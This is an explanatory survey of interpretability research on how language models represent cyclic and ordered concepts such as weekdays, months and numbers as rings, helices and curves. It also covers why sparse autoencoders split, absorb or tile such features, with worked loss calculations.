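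Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circle by fitting a linear map from the top five PCA axes to a unit circle, with each day at its own angle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model favours the answer for the new day, the plane contains enough information to determine the answer.

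In early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually did better than replacing the top five PCA components, though the comparison somewhat favours the circle because the PCA edit left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the old day could interfere. The circle edit removed those traces by averaging. Engels and colleagues also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the model's answer depended on the angle.

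They repeated the Mistral edits with the plane that their SAE search had found at layer 8, and the results showed that the split latents had jointly located a plane the model uses. They measured the effect as the model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The SAE plane gave −2.01 and the directly fitted circle gave −2.58. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted circle gave 0.03.

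### Between Monday and Tuesday

Weekdays arranged in a ring in calendar order might still be seven separate states, and Engels and colleagues noted that their weekday points sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late phrase closer to Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) later fitted a smooth curve through the weekday activations and found that the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved activations along it.

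Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, retested both results, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviour again changed smoothly when they moved activations at layer 28, near the output. When they moved activations at layer 2, before most of the model's computation, behaviour stayed nearly constant around each weekday and shifted quickly in between.

The researchers also found that time of day has its own direction. In prompts that combined a clock time with a weekday, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved days by similar amounts. When the researchers moved a weekday halfway to its neighbour, the model's prediction of when a train would leave changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along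 the off-ring direction from early to late changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved along the line from one day towards the centre of the ring, and the average radius was 21–27% smaller when the two days were equally likely. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together rather than rotating them around the ring.

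This weakens "midnight on Tuesday" as evidence for continuity, at least in the weekday ring. But a concept with seven named values is unlikely to form a continuum, and Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour for later work. The step-like pattern also weakened but did not disappear when they excluded the weekday words from the model's output. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity to small changes identifies a real state.

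If each day has its own spoke, the strict definition classes the weekday feature as a mixture, because we can rotate the axes so that Monday varies along one coordinate and every other day lies off that line. Splitting would then have a natural stopping point at seven latents, as the discrete account predicts. These latents would still differ from those for one-hot dog breeds. On an evenly spaced flat ring, the directions of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a readout for Monday also responds strongly to Tuesday.

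### Numbers on a helix

Numbers are a harder case for a list of latents because they have both size and repeating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, with most of the detail on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They approximated the activation for a number a as a linear combination of nine functions:

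a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and here four circles share the same line. The circle with period T = 10 encodes the last digit, so 7, 17 and 27 have the same position on it. The circle with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then inserted the fitted activation for a into a prompt with a different first number and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the same number of PCA axes by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the nine functions are not flexible enough to work for every arrangement of the numbers. Numbers that the researchers left out of the fit also had sensible positions, which is some evidence of continuity, although the test used only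 whole numbers.

The helix is an incomplete description, since the PCA axes did better than it for integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and finding x in x − a = 0. A dictionary could also divide the helix in different ways. It could have a latent for all numbers ending in 7, which share one position on the T = 10 circle regardless of where they fall on the line. It could also have a latent for just the number 37, which would correspond to a single point on all four circles and the line.

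In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition for calendar arithmetic, although a model could in principle move around the month ring by the required number of steps. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 and later converts 14 into February. When they copied the intermediate result from month prompts into addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

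The sum has the periods of base-10 numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12 for the months of a year. It emerges at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22–25. A ring for the month in the question was present throughout, at that month's own token. The edits by Engels and colleagues are consistent with this, since they show that the model uses the input ring to identify the starting day or month, but not that it calculates by moving around the ring. For this task, twelve separate month latents might therefore preserve everything the later layers use.

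### Distances along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) consider why a model would place neighbouring values close together. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between any two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. The framework also covers categories, with distances measured along a tree.

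They assume that each value has its own unit vector and that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls in proportion to the squared distance:

cosine ≈ 1 − k d²

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so here it is about 2k d². A short step of length d in the concept therefore becomes a step of length √(2k) d between activations. Adding up many short steps gives the paper's theorem that the length of any path along the feature manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept. The manifold can still bend, because straight-line distances between activations need not be proportional to distances in the concept.

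A linear readout can recover a value from a simple arc. If the curve bends through more dimensions, linear readouts can also compute the value's square and other functions of it. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month rings in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which the usual flat plots don't show.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years in GPT-2 small, using activations rebuilt from the group of SAE features that Engels and colleagues found. The years fell along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Their spacing did not match calendar time, because recent years were further apart. Distances based on the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. Modell and colleagues adopted this scale after the calendar scale failed, so the fit describes the curve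 well but doesn't confirm a prediction. They also tested dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model. After they reduced the vectors to a few PCA axes, ordinary calendar distance gave a correlation of 0.97.

They conjecture that SAE latents trace such curves and that this causes much feature splitting, but they didn't test it. One test could use their logarithmic scale, on which the 1990s take up nearly five times as much of the curve as the 1900s. If latents divide the curve into equal lengths, widening the dictionary should split recent decades much more finely than early ones.

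### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the shapes using only the statistics of text. They use the co-occurrence table that Nava and Wyart applied to trees, and assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. Each row is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines.

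The PCA axes therefore come in pairs. On the first pair, the months go around a circle once a year. On the second pair they go around twice, and so on. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the variance on the nth pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

when there are many words, where a larger σ means a slower fall. The first pair has the most variance, which is why a flat plot shows a circle. The later pairs add ripples, like the bending that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions. For years, which don't repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

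This derivation also connects rings with one-hot features. If weekdays had no tendency to occur near one another, all three pairs of axes for the seven days would have equal variance, and every day would be equally far from every other, like the dog breeds. In the exponential model, as the association between nearby days grows, the first circle's share of the variance rises from one third towards a limit of about two thirds. The seven days therefore never form a flat ring, and the remaining variance helps to separate individual days. Whether one latent per day decomposes the representation or fragments it is therefore partly a matter of degree.

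The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together in text. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from a table of word co-occurrences based on Wikipedia, then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from what remained. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with "May" left out because it has other meanings. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than others, and these associations are enough to recover the calendar, though number words were not enough to recover it.

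*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky. The proofs by Karkada and colleagues cover word vectors, but the predicted shapes also match activations in language models. In a language model, the ring of months becomes rounder in later layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

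### What interventions add to the plots

PCA tends to produce sines and cosines, which is also a reason to distrust the plots. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applies PCA to a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The position at step t of n along the kth principal axis is close to a multiple of cos(πkt/n), so plotting the walk on any two of these axes gives a smooth, regular curve even though every step was random. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes a related problem, "phantom oscillations", in which PCA shows waves in smooth data that contain none. Maxwell Shinn analysed this problem in 2023. In a commentary on his work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording warn that the patterns such methods pick out may not match the most intuitive explanation.

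This objection applies most strongly to the loop of twentieth-century years. Years don't recur, and activations that changed gradually from 1900 to 1999 would trace this kind of curve however the model used them. The objection applies less to the ordering result from Modell and colleagues, because they measured it without PCA. Rings of weekdays and months are harder to produce by accident, since Sunday has to lead back to Monday, but they require only that neighbouring days or months have similar activations.

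Interventions measure changes in the model's answer, which PCA can't create as an artifact. The weekday edits show that a particular plane carries the identity of the day, and the helix outperformed a PCA fit of the same size. A ring in a plot doesn't by itself show that the model uses it to answer. GPT-2 has rings for weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

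## Why a sparsity objective splits hierarchies and curves

Categories in a language model share components with their subcategories, and weekdays lie on a ring. The number of latents an SAE uses for them depends on both this geometry and the training loss. In the simplest versions of both cases, we can calculate the effect of the loss by hand.

### A parent and a child

Let a be a unit vector for "animal", and let r be a perpendicular unit vector for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A text about an unspecified animal has activation a, and a text about a dog has activation a + r. Suppose a dictionary has two latents for these concepts.

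The two latents could point along a and r. A dog text then activates both with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the second latent instead points along the diagonal, (a + r)/√2, it reconstructs the dog activation by itself with strength √2. The animal latent stays off, and the L1 penalty falls to about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity term. The second dictionary has the lower penalty whether that term adds up strengths or counts active latents.

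The same arithmetic applies here as for "the" and "physics", except that merging a parent and child takes no extra latents. "Physics" often occurs without "the", so a dictionary that merges them needs a third latent for the combination. A dog is always an animal, so the merged latent can replace the refinement latent. Merging therefore lowers the sparsity penalty even in a dictionary with exactly one latent per feature.

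If "cat" has its own perpendicular refinement, the merged latents for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the component a. In a deeper tree with one unit component for each level, the cosine is the fraction of levels that two concepts share. In a three-level tree, "dog" and "cat" share "animal" and "mammal", so their cosine is 2/3, while "dog" and "robin" share only "animal", so theirs is 1/3. The cosines between decoder directions therefore reflect the tree's structure, even though no latent points along a refinement.

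The animal latent now fires only where no child latent does, which means on unspecified animals and on species without their own latent. This is called feature absorption, and it's easy to miss that the latent never fires on dogs, because its direction is still exactly that of "animal" and its strongest examples are all about animals.

We can also separate the effects of reconstruction and sparsity. Suppose a narrow dictionary has only the animal latent and λ is 0.1. On a dog text, the missing refinement adds 1 to the loss and the active latent adds 0.1, for a total of 1.1. (These figures ignore the slight reduction in strengths that an L1 penalty causes.) A second latent along r lowers the loss to 0.2, and a merged dog latent lowers it to 0.14. Most of the reduction comes from better reconstruction, which is possible only because the model distinguishes dogs from other animals. The sparsity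 term has a much smaller effect, but it determines whether the new latent represents the refinement alone or the whole of "dog".

### Absorption in small trained dictionaries

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested whether training produces the merged solution. They made four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an L1 dictionary with four latents on sums of them. The first feature was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly.

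They then let the second feature (the child) occur only together with the first (the parent), still in 5% of the inputs. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing when the child was present. The child's latent now pointed along the sum of the two features. The other two features, still independent, were unaffected. Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, so a sparsity penalty weight of only 0.00003 was enough to favour absorption.

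Chanin and colleagues also prove that the loss decreases steadily along a path from separate latents to full absorption. Let f₁ be the parent feature and f₂ the child, and let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The parent latent has the encoder vector f₁ − δf₂ and the decoder vector f₁. The child latent has the encoder vector f₂ and the decoder vector f₂ + δf₁. If both features are present, the parent latent has strength 1 − δ and the child latent has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

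(1 − δ) f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

for every δ. The average penalty is

p₁₁ (2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone. The penalty falls as δ grows, as long as the child ever occurs.

The proof leaves the child's decoder vector unnormalised, so its length grows with δ and the penalty on a dog text falls from 2 to 1. If we fix the length at 1, as SAE training usually does, the penalty becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ rises to 1, but only from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds with a gain of 0.59 instead of 1.

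Real features vary in strength, but a merged latent can only add its two components in a fixed ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, they found partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22. The child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent direction, and the parent latent added the rest. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent stopped firing.

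Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another run, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. So a latent can absorb part of a feature that often, but not always, occurs with its own. When a latent fires weakly in some contexts, another latent may have absorbed part of its direction.

The same pattern can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE, which instead keeps a fixed number of latents per activation on average, in this case two. The data had 12 features. The parent was present 40% of the time, and the child accompanied it in 60% of those cases. Ten other features were each present 15% of the time. With one latent per feature, an activation needs 2.14 active latents on average, more than the two allowed. If the child's latent absorbs the parent,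 the average falls to 1.9, so the dictionary can reconstruct more of each activation.

### Absorption as a place where training gets stuck

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation of absorption in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They analyse the reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty, and group dictionaries by which features activate which latents. Within each group, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder, and in the encoder for a fixed decoder. Training can therefore settle at a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss.

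The smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent fires on both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other latent never fires. The loss is 1, although a loss of 0 is possible. Changing only the decoder doesn't help because the average is the best single output for both features. Small changes to the encoder don't help either.

Tang and colleagues prove that if some encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent gets several, such a partial minimum exists for that division. Hierarchies supply divisions of this kind. If an encoder can make a single dog latent fire on border collies, huskies, golden retrievers and German shepherds, another encoder can produce the pattern of absorption, in which one breed, such as the border collie, gets its own latent and the dog latent fires only on the other three.

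The two explanations differ on whether better optimisation would reduce absorption. In the toy model from Chanin and colleagues, the absorbing dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, so better optimisation makes absorption more likely. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, absorption is a trap with a higher loss than the best solution, so better optimisation could remove it. The first explanation has more support because training did reach the absorbing solution and the calculation shows why its loss is lower. Tang and colleagues prove that traps exist, but don't establish how often training ends in one. Their analysis also approximates the loss as if features occurred one at a time, which leaves out the overlap between parent and child that makes merging worthwhile.

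Tang and colleagues also prove that many dictionaries with more latents than features can reconstruct perfectly, and in one of their examples none of the latents matches a true feature. Low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. How an SAE enforces sparsity greatly affects how many features it recovers. On synthetic data with 1,000 known features, a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 84.9% of them at a strict threshold, while an L1 SAE of the same width recovered none.

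### Points on a circle

A sparsity objective rewards additional latents for a ring even though a ring has no child concepts to merge. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and N latents have evenly spaced directions. Because latents cannot have negative strengths, at least three are needed to represent every point on the circle. Four latents correspond to the positive and negative directions of two axes.

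Every point lies between two neighbouring latents, and some combination of these two reconstructs it exactly. If the point is at an angle θ from the midpoint between them, their strengths add up to

cos θ / cos(π/N)

The sum is 1 when the point lies on a latent's direction and is largest halfway between two latents. Its average around the circle is

(N/π) tan(π/N)

If only one latent may fire at a time, most points cannot be reconstructed exactly. The error is again largest halfway between two latents, where it equals sin(π/N).

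| Latents on the circle | Average L1 penalty, exact reconstruction | Worst error, one active latent | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.383 | 0.707 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.131 | 0.966 |

With four latents, the dictionary already reconstructs every point perfectly, so adding more only reduces the penalty. Each added latent brings the penalty closer to 1 without reaching it, but the gains soon become very small. For large N, the excess over 1 is about π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of it.

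When only one latent can be active at a time, adding latents reduces the error in reconstructing the ring. Halving the worst error takes about twice as many latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. The training objective therefore favors splitting the ring much more strongly when the SAE can use only one active latent than when it can use two.

In the circle experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents resembled this calculation, with each latent firing on its own arc.

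### How many directions a larger feature needs

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the second calculation to features with more dimensions. Suppose that a feature occupies d dimensions, that its activations have length t, and that at most k latents may be active for it at once. They prove that if k is smaller than d, a dictionary that keeps every error below ε needs at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε.

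The exponent comes from a counting argument. Any k directions span a flat slice of the feature's space, and the activations within ε of one slice make up roughly (ε/t)^(d − k) of the sphere of activations. A dictionary of N directions has at most about N^k such slices, so to cover the sphere, N^k must be at least about (t/ε)^(d − k). Taking the kth root gives the bound.

For the circle, d = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1 and the number of latents grows in proportion to 1/ε, as in the worked example. The exponent changes quickly in higher dimensions. For a feature with 16 dimensions, reducing the error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by 10¹⁵ if one latent may be active, by 1,000 if four may be, and by 10 if eight may be. Once k reaches 16, the bound no longer applies, because 16 perpendicular directions reconstruct the feature exactly. (That count allows negative strengths. With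 latents that are only positive, the dictionary needs up to twice as many directions.)

The theorem assumes that the activations fill at least a small patch of the sphere in all d dimensions, but many of the curves found in language models don't. A ring of months is a one-dimensional curve, however many dimensions it bends through. With one active latent, the number of pieces a dictionary needs to cover it is at most about the curve's length divided by 2ε. The steep exponents therefore apply to features with many independent degrees of freedom, and there is less evidence for these in language models than for rings.

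Dalili and Mahdavi also looked for the effect in trained TopK dictionaries with 4,096 latents. Their synthetic data had 256 features with 1 to 16 dimensions each, and each activation was the sum of four features plus a little noise. They counted how many latents supplied 90% of the reconstruction within each feature's subspace. With 64 active latents per activation, the count was about two per dimension, or 8.1 for 4-dimensional features and 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones. With 32 active latents, the count hardly changed for 4-dimensional features but rose to 646.8 for 16-dimensional ones.

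If four features shared the budget equally, each would have 16 active latents in the first case and 8 in the second. The theorem requires a budget too small for the feature, and only 8 is too small for a 16-dimensional one. But the dictionary did not share its budget equally, since 12-dimensional features still used only 22.7 latents. The heavy splitting was also inefficient, as the dictionary explained only 47.1% of the variance within the 16-dimensional features, down from 92.6%. The experiment shows that a tight budget can scatter a large feature over hundreds of latents without any L1 penalty, but not that those latents represent it well.

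### Extra directions when a basis is enough

Dalili and Mahdavi's result on the L1 penalty addresses why splitting continues when a dictionary has enough active latents, which the covering bound does not explain. The result starts from a basis of d perpendicular directions, v₁ to v_d, that span the feature's subspace.

A basis can reconstruct the feature exactly, but the best L1 solution never does, because reducing a strength slightly lowers the penalty while barely raising the squared error. If all the strengths are large enough to stay active, the optimal code shrinks each one by λ, which leaves an error of size λ along every basis direction. (Dalili and Mahdavi put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error and allow negative strengths.) The total error has length λ√d and points along a diagonal.

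A new unit direction along that diagonal has a dot product of λ√d with the leftover error. Increasing its coefficient slightly from zero reduces the squared-error term at a rate of λ√d and raises the penalty at a rate of λ, so the loss falls whenever d is at least 2. Dalili and Mahdavi prove the same for every direction in the subspace that isn't already in the basis. A simple case is the step from four to eight latents on the circle, where the first four are the two axes with both signs and the other four are the diagonals.

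They also prove that a dictionary whose spare latents are exact copies of basis directions is not at a local minimum, because rotating a copy towards the diagonal by any small amount lowers the loss.

Both proofs assume that activations are spread evenly over a full sphere and that λ is below t/√d. The even spread matters because, if a model represents dog breeds on separate axes and no text mixes them, there are no diagonal activations for an extra direction to reconstruct. The L1 penalty rewards splitting in the proofs because the feature varies in several dimensions at once.

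The proofs also assume that the dictionary computes the best possible code for each activation. A real SAE has a much simpler encoder, so a decoder that could achieve a lower loss may not do so in practice. The result also doesn't cover TopK, because the argument depends on λ reducing the strengths, and TopK has no equivalent reduction. A TopK dictionary may still fragment a feature if its budget is too small, but no corresponding proof shows that fragmenting lowers its loss when the budget is large enough.

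### Why a varying radius stops the tiling

Splitting stopped early when Michaud and colleagues varied a feature's intensity between 0.5 and 2, probably because of the limits of a simple encoder. On hollow spheres, where every activation has the same length, the loss could keep falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000.

The decoder calculation doesn't explain this. If an activation is twice as long, every strength doubles, and the sparsity penalty is still lower with eight latents than with four by the same percentage. The difficulty is making each latent fire only on its own arc. An SAE latent fires when the dot product of its encoder vector with the activation exceeds a threshold, so no fixed threshold produces the same arc at every radius. For example, a threshold of 0.71 limits a latent to activations within 45° of its direction at radius 1. The same latent never fires at radius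 0.5 and fires on everything within 69° at radius 2.

Without a threshold, a latent fires on half of the circle at every radius. An even number of such latents, evenly spaced and equally scaled, can reconstruct every point exactly, but the average penalty at radius 1 is always 4/π (about 1.273), so using more than four brings no benefit. Four latents is two per dimension, which is where Michaud and colleagues saw the gains stop.

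They found the same plateau with JumpReLU, a variant in which each latent has a learned threshold, but did not test TopK. A TopK encoder without bias terms ranks latents in the same order regardless of the activation's length, so it can select the nearest direction at any radius. Variation in intensity may therefore stop L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, but not TopK dictionaries, from tiling a curve.

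Bends in a curve could also weaken the protection, and Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how these bends affect scaling. Seven weekdays on a perfectly flat ring are hard to separate because any half of the ring contains at least three of them. But Karkada and colleagues' account of word statistics implies that weekdays also vary along additional axes. If this variation is large enough, a latent without a threshold can respond to one day, at any intensity, and to none of the others.

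### Competition between features

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so splitting a feature is worthwhile only if the added latents wouldn't lower the loss more elsewhere. In the worked examples, with λ = 0.1, a latent for a previously missing one-dimensional feature lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. A latent for the combination of two unrelated features that already have latents, such as "the" and "physics", lowers it by 0.059. Going from four latents to eight on a circle of fixed radius lowers it by 0.022, or about 0.0055 per added latent.

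A latent for "the" in physics is therefore worthwhile if the combination occurs at least 15 times as often as the most frequent missing feature. For the circle, the ratio is about 165. Feature frequencies probably vary by much more than these ratios. Suppose that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5) and that a ring is the 1,000th most common. Eight latents on the ring become worthwhile once the dictionary has found roughly the 30,000 most common features, and 24 become worthwhile at about 200,000, because the features still missing are rarer while the ring is unchanged.

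Michaud and colleagues turn this competition into a general model, which they adapted from Ari Brill's work on how neural networks allocate their capacity. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

They assume that pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), so a larger α means that frequencies fall faster. The loss on each feature is n^(−β), so a smaller β means that a feature keeps rewarding additional latents for longer. At the best allocation, one more latent brings the same gain wherever it goes, which makes nᵢ proportional to i^(−γ), with

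γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the latents spread far down the list of features, so the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is below α, γ is above 1 and the most common features take a fixed share of all latents, however wide the dictionary. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, for example, making the dictionary ten times as wide yields about 4.5 times as many features, and the most common feature takes about 40% of the latents.

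A single manifold feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues numerically calculated the best allocation of latents for a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others needed one latent each, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents divided up the manifold. The calculation doesn't show that training an SAE of that size would produce the same result.

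A circle would not cause this problem, because its remaining excess loss falls as 1/N², which corresponds to a β of 2. The covering bound suggests a rough condition for features with more dimensions. If only one latent may be active and the squared error falls as fast as the bound allows, the error for a feature that fills d dimensions falls as N^(−2/(d − 1)). This corresponds to a β of 2/(d − 1), which is below 0.5 only when d is greater than five. Rings of weekdays or months may receive more latents as a dictionary grows, but they are unlikely to use up most of it.

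The model also assumes that each latent belongs to one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates this. A merged dog latent represents both "animal" and "dog", so the model describes competition between separate features better than splitting within a hierarchy.

### Which regime real dictionaries are in

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds cause this problem in practice, because they don't know α or β for a real language model. Estimating α requires the frequencies of the model's true features, but researchers can observe only how often latents fire. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of open SAEs, firing frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Assuming latents match features one to one, Michaud and colleagues interpret these slopes as an α of roughly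 0.5 to 0.7. By their formula, however, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α about −0.4 to −0.3 over the measured range and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither interpretation is reliable, because absorption and tiling both change how often latents fire.

Their second approach, which they call highly speculative, was to look at how language models' loss falls as the models grow. If each improvement comes from learning another feature, published measurements imply an α between 0.07 and 0.34.

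β depends on the shape of the features. Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is below the lowest positive estimate of α. When the radius varies, the loss stops falling so early that β is effectively infinite. Since the weekday and month rings vary in radius, Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

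Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded decoder directions, a direct sign of tiling, in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had no very close neighbour. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, each such neighbour was dead: it did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents near them responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold there and then switched off latents that came too close together.

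This check can detect only fine tiling. On a flat ring, neighbouring latents have a cosine above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 of them. With eight latents, the cosine between neighbours is 0.71. Features with many dimensions can hold more latents before neighbours get that close. Among ten thousand random directions in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.94 with it. The result is therefore evidence against rings with dozens of live latents in these SAEs, but not against moderate splitting of rings or heavy splitting of features with more dimensions.

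### What fixes the borders between pieces

The loss also determines where one latent's range ends and the next begins. But on an evenly filled circle, the borders are arbitrary because rotating all the latents by the same angle doesn't change the loss.

If the activations instead sit only at seven evenly spaced points, as they nearly would if weekdays were separate states, seven latents that point at the days have a penalty of exactly 1, and adding an eighth doesn't lower it. Rotating the seven latents by half a step puts each day between two of them and raises the penalty to 1.11.

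In a hierarchy, the model's representation determines the boundary of a dog latent, because the refinement r is present for dogs and absent for other animals. The loss still determines which animals get latents. Adding a latent reduces the loss by roughly the frequency of the concept times the squared length of its refinement, so a common animal will usually split off before a rare one, even if the model represents both equally clearly. At a given width, the general animal latent covers the species that don't have their own latents. Which species these are depends on the amount of text about each one, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents, even when the hierarchy in the model stays the same.

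Real geometry in the model can therefore lead to splitting, but the sparsity objective determines the number of pieces and, on a continuous curve, leaves the borders between them arbitrary. So the number of latents that replace a broad latent is a poor estimate of how many distinct concepts the model has.

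## Groups of latents that cover one curve

Bhalla and colleagues studied how trained dictionaries divide the curves for weekdays, years, temperatures and similar concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Gurnee and colleagues studied how they divide the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count the characters in a line of text. In both models, a group of latents together preserves the curve, but no single latent represents it. The two teams disagree about whether another dictionary would divide the curve in the same places.

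### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that the text involves. For a sentence about a hot Tuesday, one point lies on the temperature curve and another on the weekday ring. A concept with a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray.

Each manifold fits into a flat k-dimensional subspace, where k can exceed the number of coordinates that specify a position on the manifold. One angle specifies a position on a circle, but the circle needs a plane, so k is 2. For a helix, k is 3.

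An SAE achieves subspace capture if one fixed set S of at most k latents can rebuild every point m on the manifold to within a small error ε:

‖m − Σ fᵢ dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with the sum taken over S

The latents in S work like coordinate axes, and their strengths change smoothly along the curve. (Taken literally, the limit of k is too strict for a full circle, which needs at least three latents.)

In shattering, each latent fires on its own patch of the manifold, and the patches hardly overlap. The number of latents then depends on the manifold's size rather than on k. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve. No set of k latents accounts for the whole curve.

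Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude most tiling. For a circle, they require every pair of decoder directions in the dictionary to have a cosine similarity between −1/3 and 1/3. Three directions in one plane can't satisfy this, so the theorem covers only dictionaries with at most two latents in the circle's plane.

A dictionary can also store landmark points instead of directions and rebuild an activation as a weighted average of landmarks. Such a dictionary can't separate two curves that occur together. A landmark near the activation for a hot Tuesday combines the heat and the day, so it lies far from both the temperature curve and the weekday ring. Directions avoid this problem because their contributions add up, and the part that belongs to one curve can be read separately.

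### Known curves in synthetic data

Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds to produce all three regimes in one setting. They used six versions each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments, and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million data points and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

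The capture score measures how well a group of latents, at the strengths the SAE gives them, reproduces a manifold's contribution. The group is built separately for each manifold, one latent at a time, by adding the latent whose direction explains the most of what remains. A manifold counts as captured if the score is near 1 with only k latents.

When very few latents were active, the SAE shattered the manifolds. When a moderate number were active, a compact group of latents spanned each manifold's subspace (capture). When many were active, redundant latents fired at every point (dilution).

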